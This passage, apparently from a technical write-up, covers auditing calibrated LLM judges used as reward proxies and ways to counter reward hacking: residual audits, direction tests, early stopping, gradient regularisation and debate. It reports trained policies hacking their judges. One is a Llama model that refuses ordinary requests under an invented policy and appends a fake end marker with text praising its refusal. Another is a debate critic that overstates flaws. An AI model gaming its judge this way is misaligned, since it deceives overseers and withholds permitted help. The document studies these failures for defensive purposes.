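For the policies that passed, calibration improved the estimates of their values more than their ranking. It cut the typical error in a policy's estimated value from 0.083 to 0.023. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while those from the best calibrated method contained it about 95% of the time. The raw scores already put 90.9% of policy pairs in the right order, and calibration with length as an extra input raised this to 94.4%.

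They also tried to avoid sampling the new policies by reweighting the base policy's old answers with probability ratios. This method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about chance, even after they stabilised the weights. One reason is that small differences in probability per word multiply over a long answer, so the old sample contains almost nothing typical of the new policy. The computed probabilities were also unreliable, even for the copy of the base model with a new seed. An audit therefore needs new answers sampled from the policy being checked.

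A separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers varied the mix of labels in the calibration set. The first answer was better in about 51% of test pairs. Calibrating on a set where this share was 30% made the estimates 0.14 too low, and a share of 70% made them 0.14 too high. A correction based on the judge's error rates stayed within 0.007 of the truth, for the same reason that Cai and colleagues' correction stays right as a policy improves. But when the calibration and test sets had the same mix, the error-rate correction had a typical error of 0.032, compared with 0.009 for calibration.

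None of these policies had been trained against the cheap judge. The audit can detect a large failure like the unhelpful policy, but that policy was bad by design, and an optimised policy may be bad in ways that are harder to spot. The trusted judge was also a model, GPT-5, so passing the audit shows only agreement with that model. The risk is greater if a model judges its own work. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, with unit tests providing the true reward, the average residual was −0.065, a gap that a 100-label audit could miss.

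### What a pass can hide

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half of the optimised policy's outputs score 4 and are worth 0.1 more than f predicts, while the other half score 5 and are worth 0.1 less. The average residual is zero, so the calibration passes the audit. If training continues until every output scores 5, f will overstate true reward by 0.1.

Testing each score band separately would reveal this, but with 100 labels divided over five bands, the developer can reliably detect only errors of about 0.19 or more in any one band, after allowing for five tests. Comparing the upper half of the scores with the lower half uses all the labels in one test. In this example the two halves differ by 0.2, and with 100 labels this test would detect the difference about 98% of the time.

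The same comparison works for length, tone or any other feature. It also works for log π(y) − log π₀(y), which measures how strongly training has favoured an output. If the residual tends to fall as this log-ratio rises, training has most favoured the outputs that the proxy overrates, and more training will probably widen the gap.

The average can also be exactly right while the next update makes the policy worse, because a correct level doesn't guarantee a correct direction. A developer can test the direction too. Let δ be the change that the trainer plans to make to the parameters, and let

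a(y) = log π_{θ+δ}(y) − log π_θ(y)

be the resulting change in the log-probability of output y. Two passes through the model are enough to compute it. For a small update, a(y) is approximately δ·s, so the predicted change in true reward is

E[V·a] = E[f(U)·a] + E[(V − f(U))·a]

The first term on the right is the change that the calibrated proxy predicts, and the developer can estimate it from unlabelled outputs. Estimating the second term requires labels, but it is a single number no matter how many parameters the model has.

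In the padding example at the base policy, padding is twice as responsive as quality and the calibrated gradient is (0.25, 0.5). A step of size 1 along this gradient gives a = 0.25q + l. The first term, the gain the proxy predicts, is +0.31, and the second is −0.56, so true reward falls by 0.25. The ordinary audit can't detect this, because the average residual at the base policy is zero by construction. With about 38 labels, the direction test would detect the second term 80% of the time. Establishing that true reward would fall takes about 175 labels.

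The alternative is to label outputs from before and after the update and compare the averages. This works for large updates, but small ones require too many labels to be practical. A step a tenth as long lowers true reward by only 0.025, and reliably detecting that would take over 31,000 labels from before the update and as many from after. The direction test needs the same number of labels however short the step is, but it covers only the next update, and its result goes out of date as the policy changes.

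### Policies trained against a judge

The most informative evidence comes from policies that had the chance to exploit a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 labelled answers to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three language models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

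The smaller judges learned to predict the trusted score from the whole text of an answer, so they could in principle use every feature. The table gives their agreement with the trusted judge on held-out answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Judge used for training | Agreement before policy training | Trusted judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
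| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not shown the trusted judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from the trusted judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from the trusted judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the trusted judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Agreement on held-out answers didn't predict the outcome. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point, yet training on them led to opposite results. A good test result before training therefore can't replace an audit of the trained policy.

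The policies trained on the last two judges did well with the trusted judge by exploiting it. In the example that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success, it wrote that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, followed by text praising the refusal as correct and a made-up policy banning the request. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the trusted judge's instructions to warn against this strategy did not stop it from working.

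A residual audit with gpt-oss-120b would catch the failures in the first three rows. It would probably pass the Llama model, because the proxy and the trusted judge both wrongly gave its answers high scores, so the residual would be small.

Switching to another model as the trusted judge might not help either. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues' work on combining models gives a formula for how much extra judges help when their errors are correlated. If each judge picks the better of two answers 84% of the time, four judges with independent errors together reach 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four reach 90%, and no number of judges can exceed 92%. Optimisation makes this worse by favouring outputs that exploit the errors judges share.

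People should therefore read some of the optimised policy's outputs, even if a model provides most of the labels. Reading a handful is enough to find a trick that appears in nearly every answer, like the fake refusals. Rarer or subtler tricks are harder to find, and people can be fooled too.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind avoided this problem by using competition maths, where they could check the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards), they report that a policy trained directly on an LLM judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. The judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. They suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it,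 though their experiments can't establish a claim that broad. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge held up for 100 steps, but this is poor evidence against their suspicion, because the deceptive strategy in Liu and colleagues' study took off only after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

### Choosing a response

The pattern of the residuals suggests what to try first.

| What the audit finds | First response |
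|---|---|
| The same error everywhere | Correct the reported average. The direction of training is unaffected. |
| An error that changes with the score | Refit f on the new outputs |
| An error that changes with a feature such as length | Refit f with that feature included |
| Residuals that make the next update harmful | Correct the gradient with labels, or stop |
| A trusted judge that people can see is being fooled | Change the judge or its task, since more of the same labels won't help |

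**Adding back the mean residual** takes the least work. If f averages 0.80 on the new policy's outputs and the labelled residuals average −0.12, the corrected estimate of true reward is 0.68. This is a good estimate for a report or a deployment decision. Landesberg and Narayan still prefer to recalibrate or withhold the estimate, because the correction fixes only the average.

If a developer subtracts 0.12 from every reward, the average on the dashboard will be accurate but the trained policy will be the same, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected gradient.

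**Relabelling and refitting** can change the gradient if the curve's shape has changed. In the earlier table, answers scoring 5 were worth 7 on average. Suppose the optimised policy's answers that score 5 are all worth 4, while those scoring 3 are still worth 5. The refitted curve ranks a score of 3 above a score of 5, so training stops rewarding the hack. It also stops rewarding any excellent answers that score 5, unless the developer finds a feature that separates them from the hacks. Isotonic regression would hide the reversal by pooling the scores.

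Refitting relies on the next policy resembling the one whose outputs were just labelled, so it helps less as training continues. Relabelling the judge-optimised policy's outputs worked well for Dandapanthula and colleagues' clinical notes. Refitting can't help in the padding example, though, because it changes only the curve's level.

### Put the residuals into the reward

Labels on the current policy's outputs can also supply the gradient's missing term. One way to include it is to label a random share p of the outputs in every batch and use the reward

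f(U) + (L/p)·(V − f(U))

where L is 1 for a labelled output and 0 otherwise. Any given output has probability p of getting a label, so its reward averages f(U) + (V − f(U)) = V. The expected gradient is therefore the true one, whatever the policy has become and however bad f is. Landesberg and Narayan's best estimator of a policy's average value uses the same idea, adding the mean residual of the labelled outputs to the mean of f.

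The correction adds noise with a variance of (1/p − 1) times the mean squared residual. With residuals of about 0.25 and labels for 5% of outputs (p = 0.05), the added variance is 19 × 0.0625 = 1.19, nearly five times the largest variance that rewards between 0 and 1 can have. This noise is fresh, so it slows training without misdirecting it. Labelling half the outputs reduces the added variance to 0.06. A run the size of Agnihotri and Kapoor's, with 25,600 scored answers, would need 1,280 labels at 5% and 12,800 at 50%.

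A rough correction may be enough to get the direction right. In the padding example with padding twice as responsive, suppose the developer knows the calibrated gradient exactly and estimates the missing term from eight labelled outputs. The corrected step then has an over 99% chance of pointing in a direction that improves true reward, while the uncorrected step always points the wrong way. A language model has far more parameters than the two in this example, and noise in the extra directions forces the trainer to take smaller steps.

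GRPO should not divide by the group's standard deviation here. A group containing a large correction has a large standard deviation, so the division would shrink the corrections that matter most. The method also depends entirely on the trusted judge's labels. If the judge accepts fake refusals, the corrected gradient pushes the policy towards producing them.

### Stop earlier

If true reward rises and then falls, the developer can use labels to find the peak. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for best-of-n and its variants, chooses how strongly to select. Let g(q) be the average true reward of answers at percentile q of the proxy score for their prompt. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

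∫₀¹ n·qⁿ⁻¹·g(q) dq

so a single set of labelled base-policy answers is enough to compare every value of n.

Suppose g(q) = q − 0.8·q²⁰. True reward rises with the score over most of the range but drops sharply near the top, to 0.2 at the highest score. The formula becomes n/(n + 1) − 0.8·n/(n + 20).

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.38 |
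| 1,000 | 0.21 |

The best choice is n = 5, and by n = 64 selection has done more harm than good. A developer with an accurate g can do better than stopping at n = 5 by ranking answers by g instead of the raw score. True reward peaks at 0.82, at about the 86th percentile, so this ranking brings the average close to 0.82 as n grows. Stopping early keeps the faulty ranking and only limits how much the optimiser uses it, so it makes most sense when there are too few labels to trust the shape of g near the top.

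Wang and colleagues extend HedgeTune to combine several reward models. They sample several answers to each prompt in a small set, obtain each answer's true reward, and adjust the models' weights to maximise the average true reward of the selected answers. A weight can become negative, which reverses the scores of a reward model that rates wrong answers above right ones. They report that this made selection more robust on visual questions and maths problems while keeping the benefits of alignment. The method relies on the labelled prompts being like those in deployment, and it can only select from answers the original model generates.

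For a trained network, early stopping means saving checkpoints and auditing each one. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate brings back the optimiser's curse, because that estimate is likely to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.025, the highest estimate will be about 0.04 too high on average. The developer should label a new sample from the chosen checkpoint before reporting its value. Stopping early also gives up any improvement the model could have made after the peak with a better reward.

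### Steer towards flat regions

Another approach changes the training objective without using new labels. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in its score. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

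E[r(Y)] − γ·‖∇E[r(Y)]‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This biases training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the reward. To avoid computing second derivatives, the trainer calculates the gradient at the current parameters, calculates it again a short distance along that gradient, and uses the difference.

The theory assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two very similar answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the proxy's error in predicting preferences must be. Their proof that flat regions contain few such pairs uses continuous actions with normally distributed noise, a setting quite different from a language model choosing words.

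They report that the method beat a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. It raised the GPT-judged win rate in training on human preferences and prevented judge hacking on maths tasks. In one run without the penalty, a half-billion-parameter model trained on school maths against a judge that could see the correct answers, and true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. A sudden rise in the gradient's size could therefore serve as a signal to run an audit early, with no extra work needed to obtain it.

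Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that gradient regularisation avoids regions that are flat but wrong. The padding example is such a case, because the expected calibrated proxy rises at the same rate everywhere. Its gradient always has the same length, so the penalty is constant and doesn't change where training goes. Gradient regularisation may help against brittle tricks that depend on particular formatting, but a broad preference for padding or confidence needn't produce a sharp peak.

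### Change the judge's task

Debate makes the judge's job easier by giving it an opponent's criticism to consider. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's version, one model, Alice, solves a maths problem. A second model, Bob, attacks the solution, and the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding whether Alice was right. That decision is the training reward. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer.

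The method assumes that a critic can expose a flaw more easily than the solver can hide it, and that both models try to win. If they colluded, they could still fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect training to discourage collusion as long as the models don't start out inclined to collude.

With debate, accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling, and it peaked higher than under direct training. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%.

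Bob learned to hack the judge too, by writing in capitals and bold type and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that had no limit on the length of his visible criticism. The researchers capped that length but left his private reasoning unlimited. They acknowledge that the cap may also prevent some substantive criticism. The results cover only competition maths, where a flaw in a solution is a matter of fact, which may not be true of a flaw in an essay.

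Switching to debate also means the developer has to fit a new calibration curve to the debate verdicts, because a verdict reached after hearing Bob doesn't mean the same as a verdict on Alice's answer alone. The new curve needs regular audits too, because Bob keeps learning during training, which can change what a favourable verdict means even when the answer stays the same.
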